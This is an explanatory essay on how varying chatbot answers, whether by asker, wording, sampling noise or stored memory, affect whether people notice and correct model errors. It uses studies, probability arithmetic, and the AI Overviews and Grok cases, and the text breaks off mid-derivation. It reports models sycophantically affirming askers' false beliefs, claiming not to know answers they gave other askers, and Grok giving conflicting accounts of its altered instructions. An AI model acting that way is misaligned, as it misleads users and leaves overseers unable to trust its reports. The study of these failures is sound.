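# Whether People Can Catch a Language Model's Errors When Its Answers Vary with the Asker and the Wording

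## What it means for a model to give the same answer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to write answers one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks, whereas an encyclopedia shows every reader the same entry. Two people can ask a chatbot the same question and come away with opposite beliefs, and few people see what it wrote for anyone else.

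Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example about monosodium glutamate (MSG), a common flavor enhancer. One asker wants the model to confirm that MSG is safe and just adds flavor, and the model replies that it is totally safe. Another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful, and the model agrees and warns against eating too much. Each reply looks sensible alone, and the conflict shows only when someone compares them. Pres and colleagues class this as sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the asker seems to believe or want. They blame training methods that score each reply separately, without checking whether the two askers got opposite answers.

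They also give an example of two consistent replies. The first asker is told yes, with the caution that too much MSG is not good for you. The second is corrected and told that research shows MSG is safe. Both replies can be true at once, even though one agrees with the asker and the other disagrees. Consistent replies must make the same claim but can word it differently.

### Why answers vary

Some of the variation comes from chance. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one, which should make answers repeatable.

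Even at temperature 0, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. That difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were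 identical.

Noise of this kind matters most when the model is uncertain about the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a grammar and translation benchmark, found that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0, so users cannot always turn the randomness down.

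Rewording a prompt adds variation on top of the noise. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini, and that small changes to the prompt raised this to 57%. Those figures count any change in the text, however trivial. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead graded the answers of 13 models to carefully checked paraphrases of questions on facts and mathematics. In the worst case, the same model's answers received conflicting grades in 47% of the sets of paraphrases. Rewording does not always have this effect. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, four models showed no statistically reliable shift when the researchers reworded the prompts and discarded every rewrite that either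 of two checking models rejected.

A model's answer can also change with the asker. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, simulated conversations that revealed a user's first language, education, insurance status or manner of speaking, and ended each one with an unchanged benchmark question. Answers from GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral models flipped between correct and incorrect. Answers can change even when people don't state who they are. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, put real conversations from people of known background before identical questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and pay. Two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, changed their responses with the writer's ethnicity and gender, in some of these areas on more than half the questions. For medicine and law, the researchers had picked the questions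 on which each model was least certain, which makes a shift easier to produce. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models became more sycophantic when the asker used confident language or had a role that suggested authority.

Many chatbots also keep notes on each user from one conversation to the next. This is a form of personalization, which means adapting answers to an asker's stated or inferred traits, history or preferences. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a simple failure. A user who likes strong rhythms asks for audio to fall asleep to, the system retrieves the stored preference because it also concerns music, and the model recommends fast tracks. One conversation can be enough to distort factual answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B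 answered 77.8% of a set of questions about chakras correctly with no prior conversation, and none correctly after a conversation about chakras. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%, so a test on unrelated questions would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

The language of a question affects some models' answers more than others'. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral did so on 50.0%. A ballot choice is neither true nor false, so these differences alone do not reveal factual errors. But a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), lists studies that found factual information and medical advice differing between languages.

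A chatbot that searches the web can also give different answers because a new wording can bring back different pages, and the pages themselves change. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that retrieved documents tie answers to authoritative sources, but argues that the model must still answer equivalent questions alike. The model behind a product name can change too. OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o after users grew frustrated with its sycophancy, so people who asked the same question before and after the rollback were using different models. Some services also route each question to one of several models without making the choice obvious to the user.

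### What has to match

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of consistency. Novikova and colleagues found many narrow definitions in the literature, some of which contradict each other, so this section defines a few terms.

An *assertion* is a claim that an answer presents as true and that can be true or false. *Cross-query consistency* means that a model makes compatible assertions when the same question comes in different words. *Cross-user consistency* means that it makes compatible assertions when different people ask the same question. Both the asker and the wording changed in the MSG pair, so it tests the two kinds of consistency together. To find out which change affected the answer, an experimenter has to vary one at a time.

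Both properties are distinct from accuracy. A model that calls MSG a poison in every conversation is consistent but wrong, and overall accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's grade on the original wording with its majority grade across the paraphrases. Accuracy differed by only 2.3 percentage points, but the grade differed on 21.8% of the questions. Gains on some questions can offset losses on others, and a switch between a wrong answer and no attempt does not affect accuracy. Some of the changes must have been such switches, because GPT-3.5 was right on only 9.1% of the questions in their original wording and 6.8% by majority, too few for every change to involve a correct answer. The only grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so a model that named one wrong city and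 then another counted as stable, although it had contradicted itself.

To measure agreement among repeated samples, a tester runs the identical prompt many times and counts how often the answers match. This shows how consistent the model is on that one prompt, but a model can be consistent on each wording and still change its answer from one wording to the next. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this agreement separately from correctness. Over 20 runs per question, Gemma-3 gave its most frequent answer 99.65% of the time on average, but all the models were limited in how reliably they gave the correct answer.

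Logical coherence is about whether a model's answers to different questions are compatible. If a model says that Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn, it should deny that the Matterhorn is higher than Mont Blanc. Novikova and colleagues list several such rules, including negation (a claim and its opposite cannot both be true) and transitivity (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C). A model could break these rules and still answer each question the same way for everyone who asks it.

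Pres and colleagues put all of this in one formula. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the model's outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let R be a relation between the inputs and S a relation between the outputs. The consistency score is

$$\phi = \mathbf{1}[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)] - 1$$

The bracket equals 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it fails, which happens only when R is true and S is false. To find errors, we let R mean "these prompts ask the same question" and S mean "these answers make compatible assertions". The score is then 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. If the prompts ask different things, R is false and the score is 0 whatever the answers are. Other choices of R and S express other properties. For logical coherence, Pres and colleagues let R be "these inputs contradict each other" and S be "these outputs contradict each other". They also propose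 the score as a training target, which is the idea behind consistency training.

Because models draw their answers at random, Pres and colleagues average the score over many draws, and that average needs careful reading. Suppose a model affirms a claim with probability 0.9 and denies it otherwise, whatever the wording. Two independent draws will conflict 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, for an average score of −0.18, although the wording has no effect at all. This is the *noise baseline*: how often answers differ when somebody simply runs the identical prompt again. Now suppose that a rewording lowers the probability of affirming to 0.6. Answers to the two prompts will conflict 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. But the second prompt has a baseline of its own, 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, and the two baselines average 33%. Only the remaining 9 points come from the rewording. (In general the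 excess is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.3².)

Whether a model counts as consistent then depends on how one decides that R and S hold. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) offers a workable rule for R. It instructs a model that writes paraphrases to add no conditions, change no names, dates or numbers, and leave the correct answer identical. Read literally, "MSG is safe, right?" and "MSG is harmful, right?" call for opposite replies, so they fit that rule only if the correct answer is taken to be the underlying fact about MSG rather than "yes" or "no". A consistent model states that fact to both askers.

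### Contradiction, omission, confidence and style

Two answers to one question can differ in four ways, and only one of them is strictly a clash between assertions.

A *contradiction* is a pair of assertions that cannot both be true. In the MSG example, the second "yes" contradicts "totally safe" because it endorses the asker's statement that MSG is harmful. The advice "You should not eat too much" is compatible with "totally safe" for ordinary amounts, so a comparison of the advice alone would miss the contradiction. The two answers about Feynman's birthplace, "Queens, New York" and "New York City", look different, but Queens is part of New York City and both are true.

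An *omission* leaves one asker without something that another receives. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put personas, short self-descriptions that tell the model who is asking, in front of factual questions. When a "skilled safecracker" asked which country calls its parliament the Vouli, the model refused to help with illegal activities. Without a persona, it answered Greece. The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated persona had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know an answer it had given without the persona, and in 206 it declined because the question seemed irrelevant to the person. The models in the study are now old, and accuracy fell most in the oldest Claude model and much less in its successors.

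A test that only requires answers not to contradict each other misses omissions, since a refusal contradicts nothing about Greece. Pres and colleagues use a stricter test in their own examples, where S requires the two answers to be equivalent in meaning. This catches omissions, but it also flags every harmless difference in detail. A compromise is to set a factual floor, a set of core facts that every asker should receive when relevant.

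Answers can differ in *confidence*, which is a matter of degree. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is probably safe in pregnancy" can both be defensible, but a reader may well take the drug after the first and call a doctor after the second. Sometimes no single answer reveals the difference. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that a model would reply "yes" or "no" and found that it shifted with the asker's background. One user sees a plain "yes" either way, but across thousands of users, the shift means that one group gets "no" more often than another. A difference in the model's confidence thus leads to contradictory answers for different users.

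*Style* covers vocabulary, length, tone and examples. Akpinar and colleagues hold that phrasing and complexity may change to suit the asker as long as the facts stay the same, and in their tests personas with low reading levels received simpler language. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) also found stylistic differences: stated identity changed the pronouns and length of answers without weakening their safety caveats. Differences in length may not be purely stylistic, though, because a shorter answer has to leave something out.

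### When different answers are both right

A consistent model must sometimes give people different answers, because the correct answer can depend on their circumstances. If a medicine is dosed by body weight, a 20-kilogram child needs twice as much as a 10-kilogram child, and a chatbot that gave both parents the same number would be wrong for at least one child. Whether a landlord may keep a deposit also depends on the country.

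Treating everyone alike can be a factual error. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) collected questions whose right answer depends on the group. For example, the US draft applies only to men, and a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. They report that Claude once wrongly stated that military fitness requirements are the same for both sexes. Half of their questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same, so a model that always does one cannot score well on both halves. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) also warns that forcing models to treat groups identically may produce serious factual errors. Wang and colleagues' questions are about groups named in the question, but the same reasoning applies when the answer depends on the asker's own group, as in "Do I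 have to register for the draft?"

An asker's trait is part of the question if changing that trait alone would change the correct answer. The two parents above differ in such a trait, so they are asking different things, R is false, and their answers may differ. If the correct answer would not change, R holds and the assertions should be compatible.

Researchers can apply this test without knowing the answer, as long as they know what the answer depends on. Kearney and colleagues asked a medical doctor to confirm, for every symptom in their study, that the need for medical attention did not depend on the patient's demographics. They could then treat any difference between groups as a fault without grading the replies. For benefits, they wrote all the relevant eligibility details into the question, so the asker's identity had nothing to add. Their salary questions are more open to dispute.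 They list the job, location, education and experience, and treat the right starting salary as independent of who asks. That is the right standard for what an employer *should* offer, but someone who took the question to be about what employers actually pay might expect the figure to vary by group. Wang and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of question, normative and descriptive, and ask researchers to state which values a normative test assumes.

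The same sorting is needed when a model stores a user's history. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, built a set of 1,000 questions. Half need the user's history, and half should get the same answer with or without it. For the second half, they define an error caused by personalization as a case where the model's most probable answer is right given the question $x$ alone but wrong given both $x$ and the user's history $u$. This definition excludes mistakes that the model makes with or without the history.

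Cases where the asker doesn't state the relevant trait are awkward. Suppose someone asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, without saying where the property is. A model that silently assumes Texas for one asker and France for another may be right both times, but neither asker can tell which place's law the answer assumes. The model could instead state its assumption ("in Texas, ...") or ask. *Wrong with Confidence* reports that when factual questions were stripped of the detail that showed what they were about, five open models asked for clarification only about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, less accurately and without warning the user. *Position*, a paper on moral questions by Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, proposes that a model may depart from consistency for recognizable reasons if it makes those reasons transparent. That standard suits factual questions too, since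 two different answers about deposits can both be correct if each names the place it applies to.

### From a false claim to a corrected one

Error detection means that people notice a false assertion, confirm that it is false and get it corrected. This takes four steps, and variation between answers can interfere with each one differently.

1. **Notice.** Somebody suspects that an assertion is false.
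2. **Confirm.** That person or another checks it, against an outside source or by asking the model again.
3. **Report.** The finding reaches someone who can act on it.
4. **Correct.** That party changes the model or the product so that the false assertion stops appearing.

Whether people notice a model's error depends on what they see and what they already know. If someone who believes MSG is harmful asks the model whether it is, and the model says yes, they have little reason to doubt the answer. Someone who knows the claim is false would object, but the model may never give them that answer. Epistemic fragmentation is the state in which people can't see what a system shows others, and so can't object on their behalf.

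A checker can use an outside source to find out whether a claim is true, but has to get the answer to appear again to confirm that the model makes it. This can be difficult when the answer is rare. The "New York City" version of Feynman's birthplace came up in 8 runs out of 1,000. If a false claim were that rare, a checker who ran the same prompt 100 times would have only a 55% chance of seeing it at least once. Errors that come from a user's history are even harder to reproduce because, by Sun and colleagues' definition, the model's most probable answer is correct without that history. A checker with a fresh account would probably see the right answer and might conclude that the complaint was mistaken.

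Several reports of one error can look like reports of different errors when each quotes a different answer to a different wording, and a screenshot does not always show the model version or what the system had stored about the user. Even a confirmed and well-documented report may lead to a fix that is too narrow. Faghih and colleagues often found models that were right on a question's original wording and wrong on an equivalent one, so a developer who tests only the wording in the complaint can mistake a partial fix for a full one. GPT-4o's sycophancy went through all four steps, but it was a general behavior that a large number of users encountered at once. When a false assertion reaches only people of one background, or only those who phrase the question in one way, fewer people are in a position to start the process.

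## The argument that varying answers keep errors from being found

If fewer people are in a position to notice an error, the error should last longer. That conclusion depends on four premises, and a reader could accept some and reject others:

1. Most errors come to light because a few people know better.
2. Those people have to see the wrong answer before they can object to it.
3. Others have to be able to reproduce the wrong answer, or they cannot confirm the complaint.
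4. A correction has to reach every wording and every asker that would bring up the error.

### Who complains about a falsehood

The idea that finding errors depends on a few knowledgeable people seeing them comes from research on online advertising. *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) examines how regulators learn of harmful ads. Regulators have mostly waited for complaints, and most complaints about exploitative ads come from people with relevant expertise or interests, whom the ads are unlikely to mislead. A financial adviser might report an ad for a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report a fashion ad that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. Both would see these ads in a printed newspaper, because every reader gets the same pages.

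Online targeting removes that shared view. The tax ad goes to people in financial difficulty, and the adviser never sees it. Milano and colleagues call a person's traits, together with the content that person sees, a "personal context". Epistemic fragmentation arises when these contexts are hidden from other people. It differs from a filter bubble, in which someone sees only a narrow range of material. A person could see a wide variety of ads and still not know what anyone else sees, so showing each person more variety would not bring the complaints back.

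In a summary for general readers, Milano describes a 2015 campaign in which a company called Protein World put up posters on the London Underground showing a model in a bikini with the words "Are you beach body ready?" Only 378 commuters reportedly complained to the regulator, and a ban followed. Hundreds of thousands of people had probably seen the posters, and if 400,000 had, fewer than 1 in 1,000 complained. Some critics also defaced the posters, which could prompt other passengers to question the message, but nobody can deface an ad on someone else's phone. Milano argues that if the company had been able to show the ad only to people receptive to it, there might have been no complaints. The complaints were about a stereotype rather than a false statement, so the case is better evidence of how few people complain than of how people find factual errors.

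Applying this argument to chatbots extends it, because Milano and colleagues expect fragmentation wherever online systems filter and personalize what each user sees, but do not discuss chatbots. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) partly connects fragmentation to language models. It describes a move from models with shared defaults for every user to models that adapt to each one. An ordinary model gives the next word a probability $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$, which depends only on the words so far. In a personalized model, the probability $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$ also depends on the user $U_i$. The paper's list of risks to society includes the divisions that increasingly fragmented digital environments can cause.

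A financial adviser can check a chatbot by typing in a client's question, as long as the adviser gets the answer the client would get. Targeted advertising doesn't allow this check, because the adviser cannot ask to see somebody else's ads. But ads are easier to check in another way. An ad is a finished item that can be listed, and the major platforms keep public archives of ads, whereas outsiders have no such list of a chatbot's answers.

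Milano and colleagues imagine a sexist car ad that reaches only people who agree with the stereotype, and they expect those people to complain less than average. A sycophantic model also gives falsehoods to people who already believe them, but nobody has to target those people.

### How many people have to see an error

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on who sees the answer. Suppose that 500 people see a false answer and that each of them, independently, has a 1% chance of recognizing it as false. The chance that nobody does is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, which is about 0.7%. The chance that at least one person does is therefore

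$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$$

Now suppose the model gives the false answer only to people who know little about the subject, each with a 0.01% chance of recognizing it. If another 500 people see it, the chance that at least one of them recognizes it is $1 - 0.9999^{500}$, or about 5%.

Variation alone does not cause this drop. Suppose 2,500 people ask a question, each has a 1% chance of recognizing a false answer, and the model gives the false answer to 500 of them at random. The model is very inconsistent, since the other 2,000 get a correct answer, but the chance that somebody recognizes the error is still 99%.

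| Who sees the false answer | Each person's chance of recognizing it | Expected number who recognize it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,500 askers | 1% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 500 of the 2,500, at random | 1% | 5 | 99% |
| 500 people who know little about the subject | 0.01% | 0.05 | 5% |

A general formula makes the same point. Let $p_i$ be the chance that asker $i$ gets the false answer and $q_i$ the chance that this asker would recognize it. When these chances are small, the probability that somebody recognizes the error among $N$ askers is close to

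$$1 - e^{-\sum p_i q_i}, \quad \text{where} \quad \sum p_i q_i = N\left(\bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \mathrm{Cov}(p, q)\right)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are averages over all the askers, and the covariance measures whether the people who get the false answer tend to be the ones who would recognize it. If the model errs at random, the covariance is zero and only the averages matter. If the error goes mainly to people who cannot recognize it, the covariance is negative and can cancel nearly all of the first term, so this kind of variation makes the error harder to detect.

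The covariance can also be positive. A model might give specialists longer and more technical answers, and make its mistakes in the technical parts. Specialists would then see more of the errors than other people, and this variation would help to expose them. Researchers can measure whether the covariance is positive or negative for a real model by comparing its answers across different askers.

In the table, random variation still cuts the expected number of people who recognize the error from 25 to 5. This hardly matters if one complaint is enough for the provider to act. But if the provider acts only after three people have complained, and everyone who recognizes the error complains, the chance of action falls to about 88%. For the 500 people who know little about the subject, it falls to about 1 in 50,000.

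Large numbers of users can make up for low expertise. If each person has a 0.01% chance of recognizing an error, about 46,000 people would have to see it for a 99% chance that at least one recognizes it, compared with 459 people if each has a 1% chance. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026), OpenAI reported that roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users send a health-related prompt every week. That is about 200 million people, so a false answer to a common health question would soon reach 46,000 of them. The argument is stronger for rare questions and small groups. It is also stronger where a whole group shares a false belief, because if everyone's chance of recognizing the error is zero, it doesn't matter how many people see it.

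Milano and colleagues suggest that regulators could require some noise in ad targeting, so that people outside the intended group also see the ads. A similar mix of readers would help in the example above. Suppose 100 of the 500 people who see the false answer are ordinary askers with a 1% chance of recognizing it, and the other 400 still have a 0.01% chance. The chance that somebody recognizes the error rises from 5% to about 65%. For a chatbot, though, this remedy would mean deliberately giving false answers to more people, so it makes more sense to show existing answers to outside readers.

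The argument so far assumes that some readers know enough to recognize the error. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who also worked on the advertising paper, give a reason to doubt this in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They argue that the greatest risk from language models comes from subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased responses in a confident tone, which can convince experts as well as non-experts. If an expert's chance of recognizing such an error is also only 0.01%, then 500 people will all miss it about 95% of the time, however many of them are experts. Consistent answers would then help only by showing the same error to more people. This limits how much consistency can help with subtle errors, but uneven exposure can still do harm, because the rare reader who would catch the mistake has to see it first.

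Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still catch a model's error by noticing that the model has contradicted itself.

### Getting the error to appear again

A single complaint about a false answer is easy to dismiss until somebody else gets the same answer. If the false answer appears in 20% of runs for anyone who asks, a checker who tries once will probably miss it, but one who tries ten times will see it at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. If the error depends on the complainant's stored history, though, a checker without that history may never see it, even after many tries.

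Google had this kind of trouble in early January 2026, when the Guardian reported that some AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, gave misleading health advice. For example, the summary for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" listed numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so a person with serious liver disease might have concluded that their result was healthy. Google then removed the summaries for that query and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests".

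According to the news site Storyboard18, the Guardian could still bring up summaries by typing "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). But independent checks several hours after the Guardian published this found no summaries for any variation tried, and the top result was sometimes the Guardian's article instead.

Google may have widened the removal in those hours, or the summaries may have appeared only some of the time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information* mentions users whose reworded searches only sometimes produced AI content. If each rewording brought up a summary 20% of the time, someone who tried three rewordings once each would see no summary about half the time, and might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. They would have to try one wording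 14 times to bring the chance of missing the summary below 5%.

Whichever explanation is right, the first correction was narrow. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) pointed out that Google had acted on specific phrases, not on health searches as a whole. The technology site TechSpot added that several other summaries from the Guardian's first report, including some on cancer and mental health, had stayed up. Removing a summary also doesn't tell people who have already read it that it was wrong. A newspaper can print a correction where the same readers may see it, but someone who searched for liver test ranges in December would have had to come across the news to learn of the error.

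Varying answers were one obstacle to correcting the summaries. Another was that Google disputed how much needed correcting, because its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate. Both sides may have had a point, since a range can be right for some patients but mislead others if the summary doesn't say whom it applies to. This fault is more an omission than a false statement, and a consistent summary could have had it too. Knowledgeable people had no trouble seeing the summaries. Journalists could bring them up with ordinary searches, and experts, including the charity British Liver Trust, could comment on them. The case therefore supports the premises about reproducing and correcting errors, but provides little evidence about whether the right people see them.

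A provider that is liable for its answers has a stronger reason to correct errors and may have less freedom to leave such disputes open. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Google was challenging the ruling by mid-June (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*). A person who sues still needs evidence that the false answer appeared, which is harder to get if nobody can reproduce it.

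### An error that everyone could see

If a single cause produces an error everywhere, a provider can correct every version at once by removing that cause, without tracking down every wording. This happened in May 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists such replies to questions about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Users noticed, and Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) covered the story the same day. Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with ‘white genocide'?* (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer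 scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by sending it a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?", and it replied about white genocide. CNBC also reproduced the behavior.

The replies stopped within a few hours. xAI later said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation.

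Nearly everything about this case made the errors easy to detect. The replies were public, and readers could see that they were off topic without knowing anything about South Africa. People could reproduce them with almost any question. A single instruction had caused them all, so one edit could remove them. The wording varied, and Golbeck described the replies as variations on one response. They were still easy to recognize because they kept returning to the same claim.

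The contrast with the liver summaries does not show which of these conditions mattered most. Grok's replies were public and absurd, and a subtle falsehood in them might have lasted much longer. An earlier episode suggests that publicity also helps people find omissions, which are harder to spot than a remark about South Africa in a reply about baseball. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that in February 2025, X users discovered that a change to the system prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

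Platformer expects later interventions of this kind to become more subtle, relevant and personalized. Each reader is less likely to notice a subtle falsehood, and a relevant one does not stand out as off topic. If answers were personalized, a skeptic who repeated someone else's question would get a different answer.

Grok gave conflicting answers about what had gone wrong. When CNBC asked whether somebody had programmed it to promote the claim, it said no. When the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci asked, it said that its instructions had changed and produced what it presented as the new text. xAI's statement later broadly confirmed the second account, but at the time people outside the company had no way to know which answer to believe.

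### Substitutes for a common view

A knowledgeable person can still see a false answer when people get different answers. Providers can search their logs, auditors can set up test accounts, and users can share transcripts. Each of these partly substitutes for everyone seeing the same answer.

A provider's logs are the best solution to the problem of reproducing errors. If the provider has kept a conversation, its staff can look up the text, the model version and whatever the system had stored about the user, so they do not need to make a rare answer appear again. They can then search other conversations for the same claim, find the wordings that prompt it and test a fix on all of them.

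A log search cannot easily raise the first suspicion of an error, because somebody has to know which claim to look for. In the liver case, Google's spokesperson told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed "what's been shared with us", so the examples came from outside the company.

A provider could instead ask experts to read a random sample of conversations. Suppose that 200 million people each send one health question a week and that experts read 1 answer in 10,000, or 20,000 answers a week. An error that affects one answer in a million would reach 200 people that week, but the sample would have only a 2% chance of including it. Other AI models can read far more answers, but they may have learned the same falsehood. Milano and colleagues also object that whoever runs the monitoring decides what counts as harmful. Google's clinicians and the Guardian's experts, for example, disagreed about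 the same kind of summary.

Outsiders cannot read the logs. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains that independent auditors typically have only black-box access, meaning they can send a system inputs and observe the outputs. Some use "sock puppets", accounts that a researcher controls under an invented identity. The British advertising regulator has similarly used avatars that pose as children to find out which ads a child would see. The paper proposes that AI agents run such accounts, so that researchers can change one attribute at a time and find out, for instance, what an older user would have seen. The paper is about personalized feeds, but the method also suits chatbots.

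A chatbot may answer a test account differently from a real person. Its answers also depend on how the tester connects. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat pages and through the API, the connection that software developers use. They submitted both versions within seconds of each other to rule out updates in between. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and two runs of the same question were 2.1 points more likely to be both right or both wrong. Changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. An auditor who tests only through the API may therefore miss some of the errors that users see.

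Wang, Baumann and colleagues used new accounts with memory and chat history switched off, and opened a fresh browser for each trial. These precautions make a comparison fair, but they also remove the personal history that could produce an error for only one user. Researchers can include that history by recruiting real users. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants uploaded what ChatGPT had remembered about them, then pasted set questions into new chats from their own accounts. The same prompts could get different responses in these chats than in requests without any history. Such volunteers have histories that an auditor might not think to invent, but the auditor can't choose which kinds of people sign up.

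Invented profiles also take time to test. Ten traits with two options each make 1,024 profiles, so asking one question ten times for every profile takes 10,240 queries. Wang, Baumann and colleagues kept to 150 queries in three hours to respect the providers' limits. At that pace, testing a single wording would take more than eight days. An auditor who starts from one profile and changes one trait at a time needs only 11 profiles and a little over two hours, but will miss an error that appears only when two traits occur together. More accounts would speed up the test, but the auditor would still have to work out which questions to ask.

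Users' transcripts come closest to letting everyone see the same answers, because they show what the chatbot wrote for someone. They played a part in the Grok case, where people posted the odd replies. But people tend to post answers that strike them as wrong. Someone who believes a false answer doesn't have that reason to post it, so voluntary sharing misses the cases that matter most to the argument.

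Shared answers can also be fake. In *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 post about the feature's early mistakes, Google complained that people had widely shared a large number of faked screenshots. A screenshot is therefore weak evidence until somebody else gets the same answer, and if the answer depends on the asker's profile, nobody else might get it. A copy on the provider's own site, with the date and model version, would be harder to fake, and nobody would need to reproduce the answer to confirm it.

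Systematic collection avoids the bias in what people choose to post. Milano and colleagues describe the Citizen Browser, a project in which the news organization The Markup planned to pay a representative sample of internet users to install a browser that recorded what platforms showed them. Facebook moved to shut the project down on privacy grounds. Privacy matters more with chatbots, since a conversation about a liver test reveals more about a person than the ads on a page do.

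A few donated transcripts could still make an error much more likely to be found. Without expert help, the 500 people from earlier, who each have a 0.01% chance of recognizing a false answer, have a 5% chance between them of exposing it. If five of them donate their transcripts, and five experts read one each with an even chance of catching the error, the chance that at least one expert catches it is about 97%. But the experts would have to find those five among all the other donated transcripts.

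## How contradictory answers expose errors and matching answers can hide them

When a model's answers vary, ordinary users can catch some errors by comparing them, which would leave experts with less to read. Suppose two friends ask a chatbot whether MSG is safe, and one gets a yes and the other a no. Even if neither knows any chemistry, they can compare the replies and see that at least one is false. If the model had given both friends the same false answer, comparing the replies would not have revealed the error.

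This is the main objection to calling consistency a precondition for error detection. The four-premise argument assumes that a few people already know the answer is wrong, but in this case nobody does. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) even proposes that developers show users the inconsistencies between a model's answers instead of treating them only as a drawback.

### What a contradiction proves

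Take many pairs of people who ask the same question. Let $d$ be the share of pairs whose answers contradict each other, $e_1$ the share of false answers among the first members of the pairs, and $e_2$ the share among the second members. Each contradictory pair contains at least one false answer, so

$$d \le e_1 + e_2, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

The average error rate of the two answers is at least half the rate at which they contradict each other. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it holds even if the two answers aren't independent.

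Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 20% of independent runs. Two askers disagree when exactly one of them gets the wrong answer, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Somebody who measured that rate and knew nothing else could conclude that at least 16% of the answers are wrong. The other 4 points come from pairs in which both answers are wrong (0.2 × 0.2). For a yes-or-no question, this relation is exact:

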